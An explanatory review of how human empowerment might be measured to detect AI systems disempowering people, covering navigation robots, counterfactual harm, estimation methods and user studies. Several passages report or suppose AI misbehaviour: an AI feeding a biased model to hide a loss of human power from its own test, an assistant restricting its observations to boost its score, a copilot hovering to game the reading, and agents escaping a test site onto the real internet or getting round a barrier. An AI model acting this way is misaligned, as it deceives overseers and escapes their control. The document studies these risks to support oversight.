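Observers don't need to choose a reference policy if they only want to know which of several AIs leaves people with the most power. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used human empowerment in this way to compare robots that move through crowds. An earlier paper, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead rewarded the robot for raising human empowerment.

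The researchers simulated several people and one robot starting on the edge of a circle and crossing to the opposite side. They estimated each person's empowerment one step ahead throughout the crossing, then averaged it over time and over people. They ran 500 trials with each of four robots. One travelled in a straight line at constant speed, one followed a standard collision-avoidance rule called ORCA, and two used policies learned by trial and error, called SARL and SAC.

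People's empowerment fell as they converged on the middle and recovered as they moved apart, and it was lower in larger crowds. In one run, a conventional measure of discomfort stayed at zero until people came very close together and then jumped, by which time empowerment had already been falling for a while. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants early warning, although a simple measure of distance would presumably have fallen gradually too.

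The average also differed between robots. The straight-line robot and SAC each differed significantly from every other robot, while ORCA and SARL did not differ significantly from each other. But with 500 trials each, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Baddam and colleagues report no trials without a robot. The simulated people would have crowded together in the middle even without one, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall in empowerment any robot caused. The scores can rank the four robots, but all of them might reduce people's empowerment a great deal or hardly at all.

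The ranking can also mislead because a trial stops when there is a collision, so its average covers only the time before the crash. The straight-line robot reached its goal in only 5 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for SAC, and the researchers acknowledge that a robot with a low success rate can still get a high empowerment score. Anyone choosing by that score alone might pick a robot that often collides with people. Rerunning each trial from the same starting positions without the robot, and comparing the two runs over the same period, would provide the missing baseline, but collisions would still need to be counted separately.

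### Harm in each case and harm on average

All these comparisons use averages, which can hide harm even when the baseline is right. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it.

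To capture the difference, they compare each outcome with what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances if the agent had taken a *default action*. The harm in each case is

max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U is how good the outcome is for that person. The benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average outcomes. For the first treatment this is 0.3 − 0, and for the second it is 0.4 − 0.1, so the averages are equal even though only one treatment does harm.

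The same distinction applies to empowerment. Suppose an AI leaves Ana with 1 bit more than the baseline on half of all days and 1 bit less on the other half. Her average change is zero, and so is D if it covers both kinds of day. Counting each day separately gives an expected benefit of half a bit and an expected harm of half a bit. An average over many people can also hide losses, because one person's gain can cancel another's loss.

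Researchers cannot tell from outcome statistics alone which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived, so Richens and colleagues measure harm using a causal model of how actions produce outcomes. In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same episode with the same random events and a different assistant. For real people, they would have to assume a model or accept only an upper limit on the harm.

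Separating the AI's effects from other changes matters even more if developers use the measure as a target. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested 80 dollars and asks an AI to manage the investment. One trade is certain to add 10 dollars to her return. An AI that penalizes all variation in her return never picks that trade, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market movements as if it had caused them. An AI that penalizes only harm relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers her expected return. Similarly, an AI told to keep Ana's empowerment at last year's level would have a reason to stop her from choosing to give up a room.

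This framework does not settle which baseline to use. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. In Ana's building, the placebo corresponds to the inactive AI and standard practice to the caretaker. Whether the AI's choices count as helping or harming her depends on which of these two baselines is used.

Some cases can be judged with less agreement about the default. Under the framework, an action is *strictly harmful* if another action would have done less harm and had at least as good an expected outcome. If we count both the benefit to the user and the harm to the bystander, pushing the box into the hallway is strictly harmful, because the assistant could have helped the user equally well by moving aside. This is true for any default under which the hallway would have stayed open.

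*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. In the simplest version, as Richens and colleagues summarize it, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level and a different action would have left them better off. They object that this definition can classify harmless actions as harmful and is too difficult to compute except in simple models.

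For empowerment, a default level would be a minimum that everyone is owed. If the minimum is 2 bits, the AI in Ana's building has done her no harm, even though the caretaker would have opened another room. But if the bystander behind the box is below the minimum and the assistant could have moved the box, leaving it there counts as harm, even if an idle assistant would also have left it there. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, since it can't be determined by measuring empowerment.

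## Estimating human empowerment in practice

The examples with Ana are small enough to work out by hand, but the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. A person who has six possible actions at each of ten steps can follow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, action sequences, and an eleventh step raises the number to about 363 million. The calculation needs the probability of every outcome of each sequence. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that every extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions, so the calculation requires a lot of computation even for a simulated agent. Real people have far more than six possible actions, and they may take ten steps in less than a minute.

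Researchers therefore rely on estimates, which can be too low and raise a false alarm about disempowerment, or too high and hide a real loss.

### Exact calculation for small problems

The standard method for small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It starts from a table with the probability of each outcome for each action, and it adjusts how often the agent takes each action until the information can rise no further. Take the purchasing agent that ignores Ana half the time and then buys from a default supplier. The first round goes as follows:

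1. Give both actions equal odds, so that Ana picks each supplier half the time.
2. Work out how often each outcome then occurs. The default supplier gets three quarters of the orders and the other supplier gets one quarter.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes depart from that average. The score is Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], summed over the outcomes s. Picking the default supplier scores 0.42 bits and picking the other one scores 0.21 bits.
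4. Multiply each action's frequency by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1. Ana now picks the other supplier 46.4 per cent of the time.

The mutual information is the average of the scores, weighted by the frequencies. It starts at 0.311 bits and rises to 0.317 after one round and 0.320 after two. After ten rounds, Ana picks the other supplier 40.1 per cent of the time and the mutual information is 0.322 bits, which is the peak from the earlier example. Both actions then have almost the same score, so further rounds change almost nothing. The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest one, so the observer knows how far the estimate could be below the capacity. At the start, for example, the capacity must be between 0.31 and 0.42 bits.

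The algorithm is dependable, but it needs the whole table, which would have 600 billion entries for 60 million sequences and 10,000 possible outcomes. For real people, nobody knows what most of those entries should be.

### Approximations that use a simulator

An observer with a simulator can run random action sequences and count the different states they end in. In their grid world, Du and colleagues ran 1,000 sequences and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks. This assumes that the person's actions alone decide the outcome. If noise or other people also affect it, the count includes their effects and is too high.

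Counting the distinct end states of random action sequences underestimates empowerment when some reachable states are hard to hit by chance. An agent in an open field that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 221 squares in ten steps, but only one sequence in 9.8 million leads to the farthest square in a given direction. A thousand random sequences will almost never include it, so an AI could wall off the far edge of the field without changing the count. A thousand sequences can also reach at most a thousand end states, which limits the estimate to 10 bits.

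Counting makes little sense for quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. For these, researchers often treat the world as a *Gaussian channel*, in which each outcome is a weighted sum of the actions plus bell-curve noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) first calculates how sensitive the future state is to small changes in each action. It then adds noise to the sensors, limits total effort, and divides that effort between the directions in which the agent can push the outcome. This last step, called *water-filling*, gives more effort to the directions that respond most.

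Suppose Ana steers a motorized wheelchair that responds half as strongly sideways as it does forwards. Each direction contributes

½ log₂(1 + effort × response² / noise)

bits. If the noise is 1, the forward response is 1 and the total effort is 5, water-filling puts 4 units into moving forwards and 1 into moving sideways. These contribute 1.16 and 0.16 bits, so her empowerment is 1.32 bits. If the total were 3 or less, all of it would go into moving forwards.

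The method assumes that small changes in an action have proportional effects. A locked door three metres ahead doesn't change how the wheelchair responds where it is now, so the estimate can stay high when Ana is about to run out of room. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if a gate opens only when she pushes its button all the way in.

The size of the result also depends on how much noise the researcher assumes. *C-STEP* (2026) shows this for systems that have no real noise. In one dimension, halving the width of the assumed noise adds exactly 1 bit in every state, so the ranking of states and the differences between them stay the same. An observer could therefore report that Ana had lost one bit without stating the assumed noise, but a report that she has five bits, or has lost a fifth of her empowerment, would mean little without it. Gaussian methods remain in use. *A Unified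 Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) relies on a linear approximation and water-filling, but reduces computation by avoiding second derivatives.

*Variational* methods replace the table of probabilities with a decoder, usually a neural network, that receives only the outcome and assigns a probability to each action that might have caused it. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied this idea to empowerment in 2015. For any decoder q, the mutual information is at least

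H(A) + the average of log₂ q(a | s),

where a is the action that the agent really took. Suppose Ana enters four rooms equally often, so that H(A) is 2 bits. A perfect decoder gives the full 2 bits. One that always assigns 70 per cent to the right door gives 1.49 bits, and one that can tell only which floor she is on, with two rooms on each, gives 1 bit.

On enough fresh data, such an estimate is never too high, which suits an observer who wants to avoid missing a loss of empowerment. But it depends on the quality of the decoder as well as the person's power. Ana's measured empowerment would rise if somebody trained the decoder for longer, and fall if the AI made the building harder to interpret without taking anything from her.

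Du and colleagues found all these methods too slow for training an assistant while a person was using it. They instead used a fast but crude proxy, the variance of the end states of a few random runs. They state that this proxy assumes noise is equally strong everywhere and weak compared with the effects of the actions. An AI that shook the controls at random would break this assumption, increasing the variance while leaving the person with less control.

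Unlike channel capacity, variance also depends on the distance between outcomes. If Ana can go to either of two rooms 100 metres apart, the variance of her position is 2,500 square metres. If she can go to any of four rooms spaced ten metres apart along a corridor, the variance is 125 square metres. The proxy is therefore twenty times higher in the first case, although her channel capacity is only 1 bit there, compared with 2 bits in the second.

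In Du and colleagues' grid world, the proxy was a tolerable substitute for the count of end states. When the assistant used the count, a person trapped in a corner reached the goal in all 100 trials, taking 5.2 steps on average. With the proxy, the person succeeded in 99 trials and took 8.8 steps on average. The person occasionally failed because the inaccurate estimate led the assistant to block the goal. The proxy also helped the lander pilots, but an observer could not use it to measure how much power anyone had.

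### Learning the estimate from records

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) estimates effective empowerment without a simulator, using records of what a person did and what followed. It trains neural networks to score a batch of later states, giving the highest score to the one that followed a given moment in the records. One network receives the person's action as input and another does not. If including the action makes the true later state much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence on it. The estimate is the average difference between the two networks' scores for that state.

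Myers and colleagues tested the method by training assistants to maximize its estimate of human empowerment. In Du and colleagues' grid world with two blocks, these assistants did about as well as ones trained with the variance proxy. With more blocks they did much better, and the assistants trained with the proxy did worse than ones that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also ran tests in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, pairs with the new assistant averaged 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the variance proxy. In a ring-shaped kitchen the difference was smaller, with 8.4 points for the new assistant and 6.0 for the random one.

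The human cook in these games was a simulation trained to imitate recorded play, and Myers and colleagues state that they did not test the method with real people. Their results are good evidence that the estimate works as a target for an assistant, but weaker evidence that it measures empowerment accurately, because the difference between the two scores may be off by an unknown constant. This doesn't affect an assistant that only needs to know which action is better, but if an observer trains the networks this year and again next year, a change in the constant would look like a change in people's power. A batch of K later states also limits each network's score to log₂ K bits, so a network that chooses among 256 futures cannot score above 8 bits.

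*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapted this approach to agents that read a description of their situation and write their next action as text. Counting fails for such agents because the same situation can be worded in many ways, and each wording would be counted as a new state. The paper's method, EELMA, converts each text into a short list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then trains the matching networks on those numbers. EELMA measures the AI agent's own effective empowerment, and the experiments do not include a human.

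The first tests of EELMA used games in which empowerment could also be calculated directly: three five-by-five grids with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Across the states of each game, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the descriptions were rephrased in varied everyday language, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

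Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared four language models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but each correlation is based on only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in seven.

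The reward for a success also shrinks the longer the success takes. The results for three of the models on the Reddit clone show how much this discount matters.

| Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that solved the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. It needed more steps than GPT-4o to solve them, so it earned less discounted reward. Song and colleagues' main claim, that empowerment indicates general ability, therefore depends partly on treating speed as part of ability.

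They also report cases where the measure went wrong. One model left the imitation Reddit for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs, which gave it high empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back counted as influence. In another experiment, agents had to find a password and log in to an administrator's page. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11. This difference suggests the measure could help people notice an AI gaining access. But the true value cannot be negative, so the estimates for invalid passwords were at least 0.11 bits too low on average.

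### If the agent were a person

If somebody applied EELMA to a person using a language model, the person's messages would be the actions and the later text of the conversation would be the outcome. The model's replies depend heavily on what people type, so the estimate would probably be high even if the model flattered them, misled them or did something quite different from what they requested. The purchasing agent that showed Ana a false confirmation had the same effect. To avoid this, somebody would have to record outcomes outside the conversation, such as which supplier got the money.

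A second difficulty is that users differ in ways the record leaves out. Vegetarians ask for recipes without meat and later buy vegetables, whatever the assistant answers. The networks would learn to predict the shopping from the request, which would raise the estimated influence even if the assistant ignored every request. A developer can randomize which assistant each user gets, but not what users ask for. Song and colleagues could restart the same model hundreds of times from situations they chose, whereas people remember earlier trials and change in response.

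The record also omits much of what people can do, such as ignoring the advice or asking a friend, so it understates their power. Recording these actions would mean tracking people outside the conversation, and Song and colleagues already warn that collecting records in realistic settings can threaten privacy.

### Checking whether people get what they were after

Even a perfect estimate of channel capacity could be high when a person's influence is useless to them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an assistant could set up a person's surroundings. In the first, the person has seven switches that affect nothing they care about, and every route to their goals is blocked. In the second, the switches do nothing and the person can reach any of four goals. Over three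 steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment in the first setup and only 3.7 in the second.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power avoids this problem but is hard to estimate. Researchers can calculate it exactly by working backwards from the possible end states, but only in a small world.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something more modest that needs only records of what people tried to do and whether it worked. They define *goal revelation* as the information that the course of events carries about which goal a person was pursuing. They prove that it cannot exceed the person's empowerment, calculated for a person who can react along the way. Any guaranteed minimum for goal revelation is therefore a minimum for empowerment too. One such minimum is

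p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

where p is the share of attempts in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and q is the share of all listed goals that an average attempt happens to satisfy.

Suppose Ana's goals are the four rooms and every attempt ends in one of them, so that q is one quarter. The minimum is 2 bits if she always gets into the room she wants, 1.37 bits if she succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 0.21 bits if she succeeds half the time. It is zero at 25 per cent, the chance rate. Below that it rises again, reaching 0.42 bits if she never succeeds, because when an AI always keeps her out of the room she wants, the room she ends up in can be ruled out as her goal. An observer must therefore check that p is larger than q before treating the result as good news.

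The calculation takes almost no computing, but somebody has to list the goals, divide people's activity into separate attempts and find out what each person wanted. It also assumes that every goal on the list is equally common. Linking the result to empowerment requires the further assumption that the AI learns about a person's goal only from that person's actions. If an assistant read Ana's diary and fulfilled her wishes before she did anything, the success rate would be 100 per cent and the formula would give her 2 bits, although her actions made no difference.

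### How many observations a large figure needs

Estimation is limited by the amount of data people produce as well as by computing power. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on *distribution-free* guarantees, which must hold whatever the underlying probabilities are. No method can use N samples to give a high-confidence, distribution-free guarantee that the mutual information is much more than the logarithm of N.

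The reason is easiest to see for methods that compare true pairs, each an action and the outcome that followed it, with mismatched pairs, whose outcomes come from other occasions. If one in every N mismatched pairs were drawn from the same distribution as the true pairs, the mutual information could be at most log₂ N bits. But a sample of N mismatched pairs would contain no such pairs at least a quarter of the time. The observer could not then tell whether they existed, so a cautious method has to allow for them.

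Ten steps with four distinguishable moves at each would give a person 20 bits of empowerment. By this argument, guaranteeing 20 bits takes 2²⁰ samples, or about a million. A person supplying one sample every ten minutes, sixteen hours a day, would need about thirty years, and every sample would have to come from the same situation. McAllester and Stratos prove this limit for an observer who already knows the probabilities of the true pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates it for an observer who has only samples of both kinds of pair.

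McAllester and Stratos prove a weaker limit for all methods, which can guarantee at most 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This limit alone doesn't rule out guaranteeing 20 bits from as few as 85 samples, though the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so. The requirement of a million samples therefore applies to the usual approach, and another method may need fewer.

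Current experiments are far below either limit, since Song and colleagues' agents had less than 1 bit of effective empowerment. The limits would matter for an observer trying to measure everything people could achieve over months or years. With a million samples and the usual approach, the observer could at best guarantee that empowerment was at least 20 bits. If empowerment fell from 30 bits to 25, that guarantee would be the same before and after, so it would not reveal the loss. McAllester and Stratos suggest a different estimator that can produce realistic large values, but without any guarantee.

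They also note that the limits might not apply to a method that assumes something about the probabilities in advance. If an observer already knew that a person's 20 bits came from twenty separate switches, several hundred trials would be enough to show that each switch carried most of a bit. However, the conclusion would depend mostly on that assumption, and it would be wrong if an AI had secretly wired the switches together.

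### What the observer must know about the person

The observer first needs a list of what the person can do. For their assistant, Du and colleagues assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring square, which is reasonable on a grid. In an office, the observer would underestimate Ana's empowerment if the list left out "complain to the manager", and overestimate it if the list included a fire exit she had never heard of.

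The observer also needs to know what the person perceives, since people can respond only to what they notice. For example, the lamp that signals whether the purchasing agent will obey Ana helps her only if she sees it. Anyone estimating empowerment from records must also be able to see the person's actions. Myers and colleagues list this requirement among the main limitations of their method, noting that actions can be hard to detect in practice.

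Only effective empowerment depends on the person's habits, which an observer can learn from records of behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that effective empowerment is also a lower bound on full empowerment. A high estimate from ordinary behaviour is therefore evidence that both are high.

Estimating goal-attainment power requires the most prediction, because records cannot show how a person would pursue goals they have never had. Errors in these predictions can be large compared with the losses an observer is looking for. If a model assumes that Ana picks correctly between two suppliers 99 per cent of the time, it estimates her goal-attainment power at 0.97 bits, with ζ at 2. If she succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, the true value is 0.36 bits.

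### When the AI is the best modeller

Predicting what people could bring about over the coming years requires a model of the world and of the people in it. The AI being tested may be the best available source of such a model, especially if it is more capable than the people checking it. But using its model would let the AI influence its own test. If it wanted to hide a loss of human power, it could supply a model that overstates what people could bring about.

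An honest AI could cause similar errors through the wishful thinking that Heitzig and Potham warn of. They also point out that a prediction that guides an AI's decisions can change what it predicts. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to improve its score instead of helping anyone.

An independent model would be harder for the AI to manipulate, but a weaker modeller may miss routes by which a stronger system could take control, such as the way the agents got round OpenAI's barrier. A second AI from another developer might be able to find such routes, but it could share the first AI's mistakes if both had learned from similar data.

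People can check some of a model's claims without building a better model. Suppose the AI's model lists a million actions Ana could take, each with a different result, which would give her 19.9 bits of empowerment. She tries twenty of them at random. If all twenty have the predicted result, she can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of the list is real, which is enough for 19.7 bits. She needs far fewer than a million trials because the model predicts each action's result in advance, so she only has to estimate how often the predictions are right.

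The check works only if the AI cannot tell which options she is about to try, since it could otherwise make those work and block the rest. It also does not show whether the options will still be there next year. And nobody can try out some of the most important options at random, such as shutting down an AI system that a hospital depends on.

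## Whether the measure tracks what people can do and feel

A correctly calculated estimate of empowerment can still be a poor guide to how people are doing. Before trusting it, an observer would want evidence that it falls when people become less able to do things, and would want to know whether people notice the loss. Most of the experiments with real people tested assistants or theories of motivation, so they answer these questions only indirectly.

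### Landing a spacecraft with help

In the grid simulation by Du and colleagues, where heavy blocks trapped a person, the goal-guessing assistant also sometimes failed when it treated every square as a possible goal. With its help, the person reached the true goal in 90 per cent of trials from a corner of the grid and 50 per cent from the centre. With the assistant that raised empowerment, the person reached it in every trial. Successful trips from the centre were shorter with the goal-guessing assistant, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 4.8.

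These averages leave out the runs in which the goal-guesser failed. In those runs, the person waited beside the blocked goal, giving no further clues, until time ran out at 1,000 steps. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the goal-guesser's average from the centre would be about 501.

The person on the grid was a simple program, so the landing experiment is the better test. Du and colleagues believed it was the first successful use of the idea to help real people. Each of the 20 participants had 25 practice flights, then flew 50 times with each of two copilots, only one of which the researchers had trained partly to raise empowerment. The order varied, and nobody told participants how the copilots differed. The rise in successful landings, from 17 to 33 per cent, had a p-value below 0.0001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the copilots were really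 equally good.)

Participants also rated statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are three of the seven:

| Statement | With empowerment | Without | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode my useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

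With seven statements, one might show a difference by luck. After a correction for this, only the statement about the task being easier shows a significant difference. The gap in felt control was larger, but participants' answers about it varied more. With only 20 people, the result fits either a real improvement in felt control or none.

Participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that even the empowerment copilot overrode useful commands. Their comments suggest that it kept the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most could still manage, since a slow and stable craft is easier to guide.

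A higher landing rate also does not show that pilots had more control. In preliminary tests, one simulated pilot never touched the controls, so it had no influence on whether the lander landed. The lander never landed successfully without a copilot, but it did so in 9.7 per cent of flights with the best empowerment copilot and 5.9 per cent with the best ordinary one. Some of the improvement among real people could likewise have come from the copilot flying better rather than from people being able to do more. The study also had no condition in which people flew alone, so it cannot show whether either copilot left them with more control than they would have had alone.

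### A high reading and a blocked goal

Du and colleagues' copilot hovered when they gave the empowerment term too much weight. In a simplified example of why this happens, a landing earns 100 points and ends the flight, while the empowerment term adds a bonus for every step in the air. If the pilot could land after 300 steps but the copilot can stay up for 1,000, hovering earns more once the bonus exceeds about 0.14 points per step. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. They had to count landings to find this out, because hovering raised the empowerment reading, so the reading alone could not have shown that the weight was too high.

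One problem was that the reading did not isolate the pilot's power. It reflected the spread of the lander's positions, which the pilot and copilot both influenced. A copilot that overrode all the pilot's commands could keep the reading high even though the pilot had no influence. Measuring the channel from the pilot's own commands to the lander's position would fix this.

Measuring empowerment would do little to expose a copilot that obeyed every command except those needed to land. Suppose the pilot can steer to any of 100 positions in the air or to the landing site. Losing the landing site lowers her empowerment only from 6.66 to 6.64 bits, even though it is the only place she wants to go. Goal-attainment power would fall by the same amount if all 101 positions were on that measure's list of goals. An observer who saw only the reading would have no reason to suspect that she could not reach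 her one goal.

A successful landing greatly lowers the empowerment reading because a lander on the ground can no longer move anywhere else. People often use up options to get what they want, so an observer needs a separate record of whether they got it.

### Programmers with an assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested its text-completing assistant on 18 programmers. The assistant stopped where the next step became harder to guess and left that decision to the programmer. Participants worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The other assistant was the same language model without the paper's training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the study knew which assistant was which.

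Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which leaves out the chance of an equally strong preference for the other assistant. A two-sided test would give 0.031, which is still fairly good evidence. Eleven participants found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance.

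The researchers also logged what participants did with the suggestions:

| Average | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

By these figures, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. Since the trained assistant's suggestions were also shorter, participants probably wrote more of the code themselves when using it. This fits the idea that they kept more control, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people dislike long interruptions. The main text reports no estimate of how much influence participants had over their programs.

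The two assistants also differed in training. The one that stopped at decisions had been trained on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and the other had not, so participants may have preferred it because of that training and not because of where it stopped. In simulations, the researchers compared it with assistants trained on the same problems to write suggestions of a fixed or random length, and it led to more correct programs. However, the simulated programmer in the main version of this test was a language model, Gemma 3, which had also written the training solutions. Results were similar with a different language model as the programmer.

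The researchers warn that a user accepting a suggestion doesn't mean it helped. Short suggestions are easy to accept whether or not they are right. In some simulations, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had about the same acceptance rate as the one that stopped at decisions, but led to fewer correct programs.

### Whether people look for empowerment

If people tried to increase their empowerment without any reward, that would suggest the measure captures something they care about. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. In this game, an object's empowerment is the number of successful combinations it can take part in. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025)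 gives the example of "human", which leads to 83 new objects, and "alien", which leads to one.

According to *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same game, empowerment matched players' behaviour better than random choice or a strategy of reducing uncertainty. This is useful evidence from a very large group of players, but it concerns how people choose between objects when nobody is taking options away. It doesn't show that an observer could tell from a player's behaviour that somebody had removed half the combinations.

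*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of 24 adults and 26 children, who were recorded playing a survival game called Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Players had no assigned goal and saw no score. The researchers counted how many milestones each player reached, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. For every situation a player had met, they also estimated the channel capacity from the player's next action to its result, and they added these capacities up. Among both adults and children, players with a higher total capacity reached more milestones.

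The correlation is partly a result of how the total was calculated. Situations were defined partly by what the player was carrying, so making a new tool created new situations, each of which could add to the total. Players who explored more would therefore tend to score higher even if they didn't care about empowerment.

The total can hardly fall, which is a bigger problem for detecting disempowerment. A player who dies in Crafter loses everything and starts again in a new world, but the total still includes every situation from earlier lives. It therefore measures what the player has learned to do so far rather than what they can do now. An observer could avoid this by reporting only the capacity of the current situation.

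Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how they describe the game's states. The analysis also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reported that children who talked to themselves more had significantly higher empowerment, but this link is no longer significant in the later version. Both versions report the link between empowerment and milestones.

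### Feeling absorbed without being in control

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, compared a quantity related to empowerment with what people feel. They propose that flow, the experience of being immersed in an activity, increases with the mutual information between a means and an end, such as hitting a target and winning a prize.

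In their main game, a tile appears and the player tries to press a key before it disappears. Hitting the tile improves the chance of winning ten cents. The researchers secretly controlled the hit rate by making some tiles disappear after 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for almost anyone, and the others after 750, which is easy. To the player, this felt like being slightly too slow or just in time. In two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, both flow and the feeling of being in control increased with the information between hitting the tile and winning.

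Lidayan and colleagues cite this as a link between empowerment and flow. It may not show that people can feel how much empowerment they have, though, because the "means" in this theory is a result, such as a hit, and not the player's choice of action. The difference matters when a player tries and fails, for example in a game where a hit always wins, a miss never does, and the player chooses only whether to try.

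| Hit rate when trying | Information between hit and win (bits) | Player's empowerment over winning (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The middle column assumes that the player always tries, as the game encourages. Raising the hit rate from 50 to 80 per cent almost doubles the player's empowerment, but the theory predicts less flow. It also predicts equal flow at 20 and 80 per cent, although the player has more than five times as much empowerment at 80. The players' answers broadly followed the theory. Melnikoff and colleagues used those answers to predict flow for every combination of hit rate and chance of winning, and the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the information between hits and wins.

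In another experiment, a miss cost nothing in one version of the game and two cents in another. In a third version, chance decided whether a miss cost nothing or two cents. Players reported the most flow in the third version, even though they had no influence over the extra uncertainty. Their ratings of control did not follow the same pattern.

A later experiment shows even more clearly that people can feel more flow without having more influence. In it, 397 people played two hand games against a computer that moved at random. Their chance of winning was the same whatever they did, so their empowerment over the result was zero in both games. Yet they reported more flow and enjoyment in Rock, Paper, Scissors than in a game of guessing odds and evens.

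Taking part did matter, since the information between hits and wins no longer predicted flow for participants who only watched the tile game. People may need to be involved to feel absorbed, but they don't need much influence. An observer who used engagement or enjoyment to check an empowerment estimate could therefore reject a good estimate or accept a bad one.

### When developers train on the measure

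The hovering copilot raised its reading by sacrificing what the pilot wanted. Training on one version of a measure can also fail to raise another version of it. Lidayan and colleagues trained some artificial agents to visit as wide a variety of states as possible in Crafter, but on the researchers' own measure of variety, these agents scored lower than agents trained with other rewards.

They suggest that the two calculations described the game differently. The agents' reward used all the detail they received from the game, much of it meaningless variation, while the researchers' measure covered mainly what the player was facing and carrying. This test measured the variety of an agent's own states, not human empowerment, but an assistant trained on a poor description of people's lives could fail in the same way. Its developers would see people's measured empowerment rise during training,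 and would discover the problem only by using a measure based on a better description.

That is a good reason to keep one measure out of training, as Yang and colleagues first did with the bystander's empowerment. If they had reported only the user's empowerment, the assistant would have looked successful. Once they trained an assistant on both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment could no longer serve as an independent check, though the bystander's reward still could. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the tests show that a separate measure can detect harm in a simulation, but not that it matches what real people experience.

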